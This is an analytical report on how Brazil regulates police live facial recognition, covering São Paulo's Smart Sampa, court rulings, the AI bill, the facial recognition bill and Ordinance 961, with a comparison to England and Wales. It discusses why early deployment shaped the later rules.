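According to Crobelatti (2026), in *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*, the National Human Rights Council, a federal body with members from government and civil society, asked for Smart Sampa to be suspended, its records preserved and collective damages paid. It also recommended that state and federal prosecutors open a civil inquiry and sue the city.

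The council argued that for 11 months anyone with the leaked logins could have followed police officers home, or watched lawyers and journalists at work. It relied on its own Resolution 17 of 2025, which covers facial recognition in the public spaces of the states and the Federal District. It said the city had broken the resolution's duty to keep the system secure, and that the leak's discovery by journalists showed a lack of supervision.

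One of its points bears on the mayor's assurance that nobody had misused the system. If several people could use or guess the same password, an access log identifies the account but not the person using it, so the city could examine every entry and still not know who had been watching. Preserving the records is therefore urgent, because other traces, such as the address of the computer used, may disappear.

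The council cannot shut down a city programme, so it turned to the prosecutors, who have meanwhile become users of the system. In early November 2026, Grupo Sul News' *Smart Sampa amplia atuação e firma parceria com Ministério Público* (2026) reported two partnerships between the programme and the state prosecutors, one against organised crime and one to protect women from domestic violence.

The second is apparently the agreement in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Prefeitura e Ministério Público firmam convênio para usar Smart Sampa*. It adds to Smart Sampa photographs of more than 2,000 men whom the authorities have been unable to find and notify of a protective order. The purpose is good, since it is hard to punish a man for breaking an order he never received. But no judge has ordered these men's arrest. Guards will be stopping people to deliver a document, and São Paulo designed its safeguards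 for warrants. If guards stop someone who merely looks like one of the 2,000, there is no warrant for the police to check and find invalid.

The partnerships also put the prosecutors in an awkward position, because they may have to ask a judge to suspend a system their own cases have started to depend on. Different prosecutors probably handle the leak and the partnerships, and the office can sue a body it works with. Still, an outside observer would have more confidence in an inquiry by federal prosecutors, whom the council also contacted.

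### The ANPD

The ANPD has been most useful on private systems. Its note on football clubs began in 2023, when the federal consumer protection office asked it for information about clubs that scan their fans' faces. The ANPD concluded that the LGPD applies fully to the clubs, so it can fine them.

The data protection authority (ANPD) is in a much weaker position with governments, as a case from the southern state of Paraná shows. Someone complained that the state's public schools were using facial recognition on pupils, and the authority's monitoring staff requested documents. By September 2024 the state government had not sent them, according to the ANPD note on the case. Staff cited this lack of cooperation, and the priority the authority gives to children's biometric data, as reasons to take the matter further.

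The ANPD can regulate schools more easily than the police, because the public security exclusion doesn't cover schools. If a state can ignore a request about its classrooms, the ANPD can expect less cooperation from a police force that disputes its authority. It can't fine public bodies, so it can rely only on publicity, corrective orders that may not bind the police, and the chance that a prosecutor or public defender will use its findings in court. The last may be the most effective. An ANPD finding that a system was disproportionate would have given Fonseca Pires firmer evidence than the arrest figures he cited.

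### When judges have stepped in

| System | Stage | What a judge ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViaQuatro's advertising cameras | In use | Stop collecting images and pay damages | Appeal judges raised the damages |
| Metro Lines 1, 2 and 3 | Under installation | Install the system but do not run it | Appeal judges lifted the ban after about six and a half months |
| Smart Sampa tender | Five days before the auction | Suspend the auction | Appeal judges lifted the suspension within eight days |
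| Arrest at a health clinic through Smart Sampa | In use | Pay one man R$5,000 | The programme continued |

Courts have interfered with entire public systems only before launch, and only temporarily. Once a system was running, they corrected a single case. Sergipe's state government, not a court, suspended facial recognition there in 2024, under public pressure.

Four cases from one state are weak evidence for a general rule. Mendonça's keyword search missed the 2023 suit against Smart Sampa, which raised much the same question as the metro case, so it could have missed suits elsewhere too.

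The timing of a suit also explains less about its outcome than the law available to the judge. Judge Conceição stopped ViaQuatro's cameras when they were already running. The LGPD and consumer law plainly applied to an advertiser, so the judge had a rule to enforce. Thomé and Fonseca Pires had to rely on general principles and the absence of a law. Appeal judges found that kind of order easier to set aside, particularly with a public contract at stake.

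Challengers have faced objections whether they sued early or late. The metro complained that they had waited until the company had signed the contract and begun the work, and Thomé counted the money already spent as a reason to let installation continue. The plaintiffs against Smart Sampa sued before the auction, and Lorena found that they had shown no evidence of harm.

A judge could avoid this difficulty by ordering an independent expert to measure the system's errors on volunteers in the actual stations or streets. The system would stay off during the test, and the judge would decide after seeing the results. The expert examination in the metro case could have served this purpose, but it had not taken place two years after the suit began.

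## Bills and ministry rules since 2019

Congress has had draft rules for police facial recognition since 2020 but has enacted none of them. The first draft would have banned most live scanning unless a judge approved it. The later texts would permit much of what police already do. In December 2026, the AI bill that the Senate passed in 2024 was pending in the Chamber of Deputies, and the facial recognition bill that the Chamber passed in mid-2026 was pending in the Senate.

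### The jurists' draft and its successor

The 2018 data protection law left police data to a later statute. In November 2020 a panel of jurists appointed by the Chamber delivered a draft of that statute, which Melo (2020) and others call the *LGPD Penal*, or criminal LGPD. The draft let police use a high-risk monitoring technology only if a specific law allowed it and set safeguards, and only after a surveillance impact report. It also banned continuous, real-time identification of unspecified people in public security work, unless a law and a judge had authorised it for an individual criminal case.

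That might have stopped a programme like Smart Sampa, depending on what the judge has to authorise. The city could have argued that a judge had signed a warrant for each person on its watchlist. But a judge who signs a warrant authorises an arrest without considering whether to scan a whole city's faces to make it, so the stricter reading, that a judge must authorise the scanning itself, seems better. Child support debtors would have dropped off the watchlist on either reading, because their cases are civil, not criminal. They probably account for about half of São Paulo's facial recognition arrests.

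The jurists proposed the National Council of Justice, which runs the national warrant database, as supervisor. The council could have pressed the courts to correct the stale warrants behind most of São Paulo's wrongful detentions, but it would also have been supervising a problem it had helped cause.

In 2022 Coronel Armando, a deputy from Santa Catarina, introduced a successor, Bill 1515, which covers personal data in public security, defence and criminal investigation. Digital rights groups objected that it gave the authorities more freedom than the jurists had intended. Congress has not passed it.

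### Permissions and bans in the states

Santana (2022), a thesis at the University of Brasília, reviewed the main bills that Congress and other legislatures considered in these years. It found that most merely authorised facial recognition, without defining rights or duties or connecting it to other relevant laws. Such a bill would give police the legal basis that critics say they lack and attach no conditions to it.

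Part of the difficulty was a lack of knowledge. *Regulação do reconhecimento facial no setor público* (2021), a guide to the options for legislators and public managers by Instituto Igarapé and Data Privacy Brasil Research, warned that people still had a poor understanding of how public bodies were using the technology and how to think about standards for it.

The Federal District, which contains the capital, Brasília, legislated early. On 14 October 2020 its legislature took up Bill 936, on facial recognition in public security, and the committees responsible for examining its effect on policing and its legality both reported that afternoon. Câmara Legislativa do Distrito Federal's *Parecer 02 CSEG* (2020) records that the security committee's rapporteur, Delegado Fernando Fernandes, announced a correction to his opinion and then recommended approving the bill in full. *Parecer 03 CCJ* (2020)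 records that the chair appointed the justice committee's rapporteur during the sitting and asked for his opinion. The bill became a district law the following month.

In June 2022, Brasil de Fato reported that 50 legislators in 12 states and the Federal District were filing bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Campaigners also objected to its use outside policing. Many cities link discounted transport cards to the holder's face, and a mismatch at the bus turnstile can block the card as suspected fraud. The digital rights group Coding Rights has documented this happening to transgender passengers. The software compares each passenger with one registered face, so a ban aimed only at police watchlists would not prevent these errors.

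São Paulo's state bill from the same month, *PL 385/2022* (2022), would restrict facial recognition by all public bodies in the state. Its justification describes the software as measuring features such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the chin. That fits older systems better than current ones, in which a neural network learns which features matter. The error does not weaken the case for restricting the technology, but a legal definition based on such measurements could fail to cover newer systems.

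Legislators in Rio de Janeiro have proposed mandatory impact reports instead of a ban. This is easier for a government to accept, and it would give the public a document to examine before the cameras go up. But a report can achieve little on its own if, like Smart Sampa's impact assessment, it gives no error rates.

State bills also face a constitutional problem, because since 2022 only the federal government may legislate on personal data. This is a bigger obstacle for bills that authorise facial recognition than for bills that ban it. A state has to regulate passers-by's data to authorise scanning their faces, but it can defend a ban on police use as a decision about how to run its own police.

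### Stadiums

The General Sports Law (Law 14,597 of June 2023) is the only federal statute that requires anyone to use biometrics on crowds. It requires sports venues that hold more than 20,000 people to monitor their turnstiles by camera and identify spectators biometrically, and it gave them until June 2025 to comply.

The law requires some kind of biometrics, so a fingerprint reader would also satisfy it. Clubs had practical reasons to choose faces, since fans can register with a phone at home and walk through a turnstile without touching anything. Because the law makes biometrics mandatory, clubs can turn away anyone who refuses to register, whereas they would need to offer another way in if they had to rely on consent.

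The sports law also requires a control room able to watch the crowd, but the duty to watch and register spectators does not authorize comparing them with a police watchlist. When police do so, as in Aracaju in 2024, their legal basis is no clearer than it is in the street.

### The AI bill

The AI bill's first version was much closer to the jurists' 2020 draft than the version the Senate passed was. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023, based on the work of another panel of jurists. It would have allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public places only where a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. Even then, police could have used it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress. Congress would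 therefore have had to pass a second law to legalise the existing systems.

In July 2024 the Rights in Network Coalition, an alliance of digital rights groups, published an open letter asking senators to go further than the AI bill and ban police facial recognition outright. According to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, the coalition otherwise considered the bill a good guide for regulating AI.

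The Senate passed a revised text on 10 December 2024. It bans real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, and then lists four exceptions:

- **Investigations.** Police may use it in a criminal inquiry or trial if a judge authorises it in advance with reasons, there are reasonable signs that the person took part in the crime, no other means can provide the evidence, and the offence is not a minor one.
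- **Victims, missing people and threats.** Police may use it to search for victims of crime or missing people, or where there is a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety.
- **Crimes in progress.** Police may use it when they catch someone in the act of a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, and must inform a judge immediately.
- **Warrants.** Police may use it to recapture escaped defendants and to carry out arrest warrants and restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

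The fourth exception covers the routine use of every system described so far. All 1,198 arrests from Smart Sampa's face matches between May and November 2025 were on warrants, so the exception would have permitted all of them, including those for child support. It may also cover the more than 2,000 men whose photographs São Paulo's prosecutors added to Smart Sampa so that guards could notify them of protective orders, since courts issued those orders. No judge would have to approve the scanning, and the exception sets no minimum sentence, time limit or limit on the number of cameras.

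The European Union's AI Act, on which the Brazilian bill partly drew, is much stricter. European police may search a crowd in real time for a suspect or convict only over a listed serious offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use, for a limited time and place. The list includes murder, rape, drug trafficking, grievous bodily injury and armed robbery. Of the 1,198 São Paulo arrests, 341, or 28 percent, were for homicide, rape, drug trafficking, bodily injury or robbery, including robbery resulting in death. Even if all of these had qualified, along with the arrests for every other named offence, the share would have been only 39 percent.

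The national study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC concluded that the exceptions work as a broad authorisation, O Jacaré reported in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). This is right for warrants, but the Senate's ban would still have some effect. Police could not add protesters, people with old convictions or "persons of interest" to a live watchlist unless one of the exceptions applied. Detectives would need a judge's approval to look for a suspect without a warrant on São Paulo's live cameras. The ban would not stop them from searching recordings, because that does not happen in real time.

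The bill also requires that uses under the exceptions be proportional and strictly necessary, and that a responsible public agent review the algorithm's inferences. A court could use the proportionality and necessity requirement to rule that scanning a whole district to find a few debtors is excessive. Until a court did so, the police would decide for themselves whether a use was necessary. The review requirement would change little in São Paulo, where an operator already reviews every alert. The bill puts the ANPD at the centre of a new national system for supervising AI. This would give outsiders a regulator to complain to, with firmer powers over police than the ANPD has now.

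André Fernandes, director of a law and technology institute in Recife and a member of the coalition, told Brasil de Fato before the vote that the bill had improved but still had gaps in critical areas, including police use of remote biometric identification. The late bargaining among senators was instead over a passage on the integrity of information. Brasil de Fato reported that the rapporteur removed it to win over opposition senators, who feared for freedom of expression. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, said he was content with the result.

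### The Chamber's rapporteur wants fewer limits

The Chamber set up a special committee on the AI bill in April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. On 26 November 2025 he called the Senate's rules on facial recognition in public spaces "too restrictive", according to Ground News' *Facial Recognition* (2025), which translates and summarises a column in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo.

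The rapporteur seems to have little room to loosen the rules for ordinary fugitive searches, since the Senate's text already permits them without further approval. A looser rule would mainly affect people with no warrant out for their arrest. It could let police look for suspects without going to a judge, lower the two-year minimum for crimes in progress, or allow watchlists of people not under a court arrest order. The Senate's text already allows immediate use where there is a serious threat to life, which partly answers the argument supporters could make that the first hours after a kidnapping or murder matter most and a judge may take too long. For other emergencies, the rapporteur could let police start a search and ask a judge for approval within a day.

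The coalition and the Get My Face Out of Your Sights campaign replied in December. In *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), whose title gives the wrong year for the bill, the anti-corruption group Transparência Brasil and its allies argue that looser rules would be unconstitutional and violate fundamental rights. The constitutional argument is strongest against watchlists of people who have no warrant against them. A court order gives the state at least a specific reason to look for someone, and nothing comparable would justify scanning millions of faces for people whom police merely find interesting.

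The Chamber does not appear to have voted on the AI bill by early December 2026. If it changes the text, including the provisions on facial recognition, the bill goes back to the Senate, which can restore its own wording.

### The ministry's 2025 ordinance

The Ministry of Justice issued Ordinance 961 in June 2025 without waiting for Congress to legislate. The ordinance regulates AI and other information technology in criminal investigations and police intelligence. On live facial recognition, it appears to follow the Senate's text closely, banning real-time biometric identification in public places with much the same exceptions, including one for warrants.

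The ordinance applies to the federal forces under the ministry. It apparently also applies to state and city bodies when they pay for such technology from the national public security or prison funds. If so, the ministry now attaches conditions to federal money for facial recognition, which it did not do in 2019. The conditions come late, and they are mild, since a force that scans only for people with warrants already meets the most important one. They also would not cover programmes that states and cities pay for themselves. São Paulo's city government rents Smart Sampa with its own budget, so the ordinance probably does not apply to that programme.

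An ordinance is also a weak basis for such rules because a minister can revoke it without a vote. If only a statute may restrict a fundamental right, the ministry's ban is on firmer legal ground than its exceptions, since the ministry can limit what its own forces do but cannot give them a power that Congress has not granted.

### The facial recognition bill, from cameras to rules

Rodrigo Gambale, a deputy from São Paulo, introduced the facial recognition bill in 2023. He appears to have proposed a similar bill earlier, as a state legislator, to put facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and train stations, which Governor João Doria vetoed in 2021. The federal bill originally authorised facial recognition cameras throughout the country in railway and bus stations, inside train carriages, on public roads and in public offices, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Pauta prevista* (2026), the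 Chamber's agenda for the week of 29 June.

The public security committee then approved a new version of the bill, which also absorbed two similar bills. On 26 August 2025 deputies voted to treat the bill as urgent, which allows the full Chamber to vote without waiting for the remaining committees. Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., a deputy from Alagoas, became rapporteur on 28 April 2026. At the end of June the committees on transport, public administration, finance, and the constitution and justice had still not given opinions. The last of these would normally have examined whether the bill was constitutional. Under the urgent procedure, rapporteurs can give the missing opinions on the floor, as rapporteurs in the Federal District did in 2020. The bill was not assigned to the committees on human rights or on science and technology.

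Bulhões wrote another version, which the Chamber put on its agenda for the week of 14 July. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), published four days earlier, this version limits the use of facial recognition and requires human intervention. It permits the systems in bus, train and metro stations, on platforms and in carriages, on public roads, and in public offices and buildings. Users must ensure transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights. The text prohibits mass surveillance and lets public bodies sign agreements with transport companies to modernise and connect their systems.

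The Chamber passed the bill between then and 31 August, when it sent it to the Senate with a completely different title. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) describes "general norms" on facial recognition and other automated biometric identification, for public bodies and for operators of essential public services. The reference to operators would give metro companies an explicit legal basis, which São Paulo's metro had to look for in a 1974 law. Depending on how the bill defines essential services, it could also cover electricity and water companies, whose cameras São Paulo had planned from the start to connect to Smart Sampa.

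The ban on mass surveillance is likely to cause the most argument. If scanning every passer-by counts as mass surveillance, the bill both permits and forbids it on public roads. Legislators must therefore mean something narrower, perhaps following particular people from camera to camera or recording everybody's movements. A precise definition along those lines would be valuable, because central computers connected to tens of thousands of cameras could do both. Without one, police can say that a search for wanted people is targeted, critics can disagree, and a judge will have to decide.

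The Chamber's summary permits facial recognition by place, whereas the AI bill sets its exceptions by purpose. The difference matters most for warrants, because a list of permitted places does not settle who may go on the watchlist, and the summary does not mention warrants. The rule on missing people is more specific. It requires a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, and the search must be time-limited and auditable. This is better than an open-ended search, but an abusive husband could make the request as a relative. A good rule would require police to check with the person they find before telling the family anything.

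The bill's general requirement for **human review** matches what police in Rio and São Paulo say they already do. Guards held the gardener for about ten hours even after an operator's review and a street check. A stronger rule would specify what the reviewer must compare and let officers release a person in the street when the match is doubtful.

The summary gives no match threshold. Fixing one in law would be a mistake, because each supplier uses its own scale. Legislators could instead cap the share of passers-by whom a system may wrongly flag and require tests under street conditions. The summary also gives no retention period. A national limit of 30 days would change nothing for Smart Sampa, whose impact assessment already sets that period. The face of a passer-by who matches nobody is of no further use in a fugitive search, and software could delete it within seconds.

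The summary mentions audits only in the rule on missing people. If the full bill also requires them only there, the least controversial use would have the strictest supervision. Enforcement also depends on penalties. A bill could let the ANPD fine public bodies, which it cannot do now, but taxpayers would pay the fines. Suspending a system until it complied would put more pressure on the officials in charge.

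A new law would normally apply to existing systems as soon as it took effect, unless it set a later date for them. Many small towns probably have neither the staff nor the contract terms to test their software, so a short deadline might force some of them to switch it off. An exemption for current contracts would leave São Paulo's five-year deal untouched until about 2028.

The Senate registered the bill on 1 September 2026 and listed it as "awaiting dispatch", meaning it had not yet been assigned to committees. If senators amend it, it returns to the Chamber for a final decision. Both this bill and the AI bill should survive the end of the current Congress in January 2027, because each house generally keeps bills that the other has passed.

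If both bills became law, they might conflict, because the AI bill bans facial recognition by default and the facial recognition bill permits it. Brazilian courts usually let a specific law stand beside a general one, and the facial recognition bill is more specific about cameras in stations and streets. Police would therefore rely on that bill, while defense lawyers would rely on the AI bill's ban. Congress could avoid years of litigation by making one bill refer to the other.

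### The proposals side by side

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Live search for wanted people | Who authorises it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurists' draft, 2020 | Not law | Banned outside an individual criminal case | A specific law and a judge | National Council of Justice |
| State bills for bans, 2022 | Bills in 12 states and the Federal District | Banned | Nobody | Varies |
| Sports law, 2023 | In force | Not covered; requires biometric entry checks at large venues | Not applicable | ANPD, for data that clubs hold |
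| AI bill as introduced, 2023 | Replaced by the Senate's text | Allowed for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | A specific law and a judge | A new supervisory authority |
| AI bill, Senate text, 2024 | In the Chamber | Allowed for anyone with a warrant | No approval beyond the warrant | A national system under the ANPD |
| Ordinance 961, 2025 | In force, mainly for federal forces | Apparently allowed for anyone with a warrant | No approval beyond the warrant | The ministry |
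| Facial recognition bill, rapporteur's text, July 2026 | Passed by the Chamber, now in the Senate | Permitted in listed public places, with a ban on mass surveillance | No judge named in the Chamber's summary | No supervisor named in the Chamber's summary |

### What is law today

No federal statute authorises or bans live facial recognition by police. Police who use it still rely on their general duty to carry out warrants. Large stadiums must identify spectators biometrically. Ordinance 961 limits federal forces' use of facial recognition, and the Federal District has its own law from 2020. The National Human Rights Council's 2025 resolution on facial recognition does not have the force of a statute.

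None of these texts creates a national duty to publish errors. São Paulo published its two transparency reports by choice, and no federal law would prevent the city from stopping.

A constitutional amendment on public security could affect who writes future rules. Fonseca (2026), in *Brazil's Senate Passes Security Amendment*, reports that the Senate approved it on 3 November by 73 votes to 0 and then 75 to 0, but that by mid-month Congress had not confirmed its promulgation, the formal step that brings an amendment into force. The version the federal government first proposed in 2025 would let the federal level set general rules for public security nationwide. If the final version keeps that power, states will find it harder to argue that a national law on facial recognition interferes with how they run their police.

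## How early deployment shaped the later rules

Brazilian police had used live facial recognition for about two years when a panel of jurists drafted the first national rules for it, and for six years when the Senate passed a text that permits most of what they do. Early deployment may have made strict rules harder to adopt, but fear of crime could have led Congress to the same text anyway. On the evidence so far, early deployment probably set the details of the rules and removed the urgency of passing them more than it made Congress permissive.

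### Two theories about timing

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder or less likely. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard layout and offices bought machines to suit them, so switching became harder each year. Other economists dispute that the layout was worse than its rivals. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to government, where a policy can create groups that benefit from it and then defend it.

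David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to correct.

Ignorance does not explain why Brazil passed no law on police data. Congress recognized in 2018 that such data needed its own law, and jurists delivered a draft in 2020. Critics did not foresee every problem, though. In 2022, São Paulo's councillors worried mostly about racial bias, but outdated warrants later caused most of the wrongful detentions under the city's Smart Sampa system.

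### Money already spent

In 2022, Judge Cynthia Thomé barred the São Paulo metro from running facial recognition but let the company finish installing it, partly because it had already invested so much. Spending on the technology has grown since. Pereira cites a 2024 count by O Panóptico of R$969 million, more than half of it in Bahia. The amount outside Bahia is less than the value of São Paulo's R$588 million Smart Sampa contract, so the count must leave out at least part of that program.

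Brazilian law may add to the financial pressure to keep facial recognition systems running. A general statute on applying the law requires officials and judges to consider the practical consequences of their decisions. Transparência Brasil and its allies cite this duty as a reason to study facial recognition before adopting it. Once a system is running, though, its defenders can use the same duty to argue against suspending it, by pointing to the contracts, staff and arrests that would be affected.

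Money already spent is a poor reason to keep a system, and a strict rule would waste less of it than the totals suggest. A city that switched off face matching would keep its cameras, plate readers and control room. São Paulo pays by the month, so it could also spend future payments on something else. O Panóptico estimates that the R$600 million spent in Bahia would have bought 1,500 ambulances. The state can't recover that money, but it can still decide how to use next year's funds.

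There is little evidence that legislators used the cost argument. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur on the AI bill, said that restricting facial recognition would not be possible because it would affect essential sectors such as public security. He was arguing from the technology's current use, and the coalition's account of his remarks includes nothing about contracts.

### Dependence on suppliers

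São Paulo has no access to SentinelX's source code, models or training data. A city in that position may resist a law that requires, for example, error tests for each racial group, because it would need the supplier's help to comply.

The problem could be worse in Goiás. According to Transparência Brasil, several newly opened companies with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions there, usually without competitive bidding. These companies may be easy to replace, but they are probably also the least able to test their software.

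São Paulo's consortium changed its software supplier in December 2025, and Smart Sampa continued. The city seems to depend more on the whole rented service than on any one algorithm. Prodam's plan for a publicly governed platform suggests that officials want to reduce that dependence. There appears to be no public evidence that suppliers shaped the wording of either bill. Vendor lock-in helps explain why a city keeps a poor contract, but it is a weaker explanation for the legislation Congress writes.

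### Officials who gain from arrests

Arrest totals give politicians a reason to defend the cameras. Pereira quotes Bahia's security secretary, who called the system's 900 arrests in 2024 a "historic mark". Even Miguel, a critic, describes Smart Sampa as the jewel of the São Paulo right's fight against crime.

Prefeitura de São Paulo seems to have published its total of 3,629 captured fugitives on 20 October 2026, the day the city confirmed the leak of Smart Sampa data. In early December, the programme moved into the city's historic post office building, which will also house state government services and an interactive space for residents, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Prefeitura inaugura Central de Inteligência da cidade* (2026). In *Após falhas graves, por que o Smart Sampa ainda convence?*, Bolina (2026) discusses why people still find the programme convincing after two leaks.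 The arrest totals are probably a large part of the reason, since a captured rapist is more concrete than a data leak.

The clearest case of legislators defending a system already in use is the 2025 draft motion against the public defenders who had recommended a pause during Carnival. By then the cameras had become normal, and those proposing a pause had to justify themselves.

However, the dates limit how much of the later rules arrest totals can explain. São Paulo has the best-known arrest counter in Brazil, but its published results begin on 21 November 2024, 19 days before the Senate passed its version of the AI bill. Those results can hardly have shaped that text, though Bahia's could have. São Paulo's totals could have had more influence on the Chamber, which voted to speed up the facial recognition bill in August 2025 and passed it in 2026.

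Voters can punish mistakes they see. Sergipe's government suspended its system in 2024 after police took the wrong man from a football stand. Stops based on outdated warrants rarely cause that kind of anger, because the person stopped often has a criminal record or a debt.

### Practice becomes the standard

The AI bill and the facial recognition bill both moved towards what police in São Paulo and Rio already do. The AI bill was much stricter than police practice until the Senate loosened it. The facial recognition bill began as a broad authorisation for cameras, but the Chamber tightened it, and by July 2026 it set limits and required human intervention, according to Gazeta Digital's *Câmara dos deputados pode votar projeto sobre câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026).

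The movement of both bills towards the middle is probably the best evidence of path dependence in the Brazilian case. A general shift towards tougher policing would have loosened both, whereas legislators who took the existing systems as their reference point would have produced something like the two current texts. Ordinary bargaining between supporters and critics could also have had this effect, so the evidence is only suggestive.

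The proposed rules also don't fully match existing practice, because detectives would need a judge's approval for some live searches. Legislators might have let police search for people with warrants even without the earlier deployment. A stronger sign of its influence is that the Senate's text covers every kind of warrant, including those for unpaid child support, without requiring further approval.

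### Evidence that nobody collected

Nobody outside the police knows how many alerts operators discard, so legislators who wanted to cap false alerts could not tell what limit existing systems would meet. Pereira also found no published criteria for where Bahia's cameras go. In the 2023 case over the Smart Sampa auction, Judge Paola Lorena found no substantiated evidence that the cameras would worsen discrimination. Police forces elsewhere had used facial recognition for years and could have supplied such evidence if they had recorded and published the race of people they stopped by mistake.

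Some evidence becomes much harder to collect as face matching spreads, because each expansion leaves researchers fewer areas without it for comparison. Switching it off for a trial is also a harder decision for a mayor than delaying its introduction.

However, police use of facial recognition has provided information that laboratory tests could not, such as São Paulo's count of outdated warrants and the Rio officers' figures on mistaken stops.

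### Would fear of crime have produced the same rules?

The main rival explanation is that fear of crime led to both the cameras and the permissive bills. On this view, Brazilians elect politicians who promise to fight crime, and would have ended up with permissive rules whatever the police had installed. Wilson Witzel ran for governor of Rio in 2018 proposing thousands of facial recognition cameras to protect shopkeepers and pedestrians. Pereira, who links the spread of the technology to the rise of the far right, notes that Witzel also travelled to Israel to see it, along with armed drones.

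Party politics does not explain support for police facial recognition well. The left-wing Workers' Party has governed Bahia since 2007, and the state adopted the technology before Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government, also led by the Workers' Party, issued the 2025 ordinance that apparently allows live searches for anyone with a warrant. João Doria, who had campaigned for governor of São Paulo on tough policing, vetoed a state facial recognition bill in 2021. If politicians of both left and right support the cameras, fear of crime itself is a more plausible cause.

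The history of the drafts also supports the rival explanation. Panels of jurists wrote the strict texts of 2020 and 2023, and elected politicians loosened or ignored them. When the Chamber received the first draft, far fewer systems were running and governments had spent much less on them. If existing systems were the main obstacle to strict rules, Congress should have found those rules easiest to pass then.

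Fear of crime explains the delay less well. If voters wanted facial recognition, Congress could have won credit by authorising it years ago. It probably held off because the police did not need a statute. They were already scanning faces, and appeal judges had lifted both orders against public systems, so only those who wanted limits needed Congress to act.

Fear of crime also explains little about the details of the rules. A frightened public might demand that police search for murderers, but it has no obvious reason to want debtors on the same watchlist. Crime probably led Brazil to allow live facial recognition, but early deployment probably had more influence on the terms. Researchers could test this by comparing the amendments of legislators from early-adopting states, such as Bahia, with those of legislators from late-adopting states.

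### When early use led to oversight

Early use has also prompted some of Brazil's oversight. São Paulo published error figures and raised its match threshold although no law required it to, and questions from journalists led Smart Sampa to tighten its logins. Sergipe suspended its use of facial recognition after a single mistake at a stadium, without a court ordering it to.

Rio's 2019 trials offer a different kind of evidence against lock-in, because starting early did not oblige the state to continue. It did not relaunch facial recognition until late 2023.

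These checks are fragile because most depend on politicians' goodwill or on journalists uncovering problems. São Paulo's third transparency report was overdue in October 2026, and Sergipe could resume scanning without changing any law. The state prosecutors' office, which is looking into the Smart Sampa leak, now uses the system.

### England and Wales: trials, then a judgment

Police in England and Wales also began using facial recognition before any specific statute covered it, but a court intervened while the trials were small. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Its watchlists held 400 to 800 people, and its cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near two of the deployments, sued the force and lost in 2019.

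He won on appeal in August 2020. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the judges found three faults:

- No clear guidance existed on where police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left officers too much discretion.
- The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the mistaken basis that it was not infringing the right to private life.
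- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence of bias but still held the force at fault for not checking. In São Paulo three years later, Lorena took the lack of evidence as a reason to let the auction go ahead. The English approach gives the police a reason to check for bias, because they are at fault if they don't. The court considered the scanning itself proportionate because the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor, but it might have weighed a permanent network with 172,000 faces on its watchlist differently.

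The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a revised policy in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition only in three situations: at crime hotspots or places linked to missing people, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of people who match nobody, whereas Smart Sampa's impact assessment allows it to be kept for 30 days.

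In April 2026 the High Court upheld the policy against a challenge by Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), police stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the system matched him with a photograph of his brother. Officers threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The judges found that the policy limited officers' discretion well enough to fix the faults identified in the Bridges case.

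The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached equality law. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

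Although the police won that case, the British government now plans to legislate. It consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, commits the government to a statute and an independent oversight body. That body could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology, and the software would need independent tests for bias. Police could scan only where they believe wanted people could be present.

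Meanwhile, the cameras have kept spreading. The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to structures such as lampposts. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by, or about one in 2,700. The force planned to bring such cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, although Big Brother Watch had asked it to wait for Parliament. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

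The British government spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calling the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. It also cites arrests in Croydon and a 10.5 percent fall in crime there, but that figure only compares one year with the previous one, so it cannot show what effect the cameras had. As in Brazil, arrest totals from systems already in use have become part of the case for the law.

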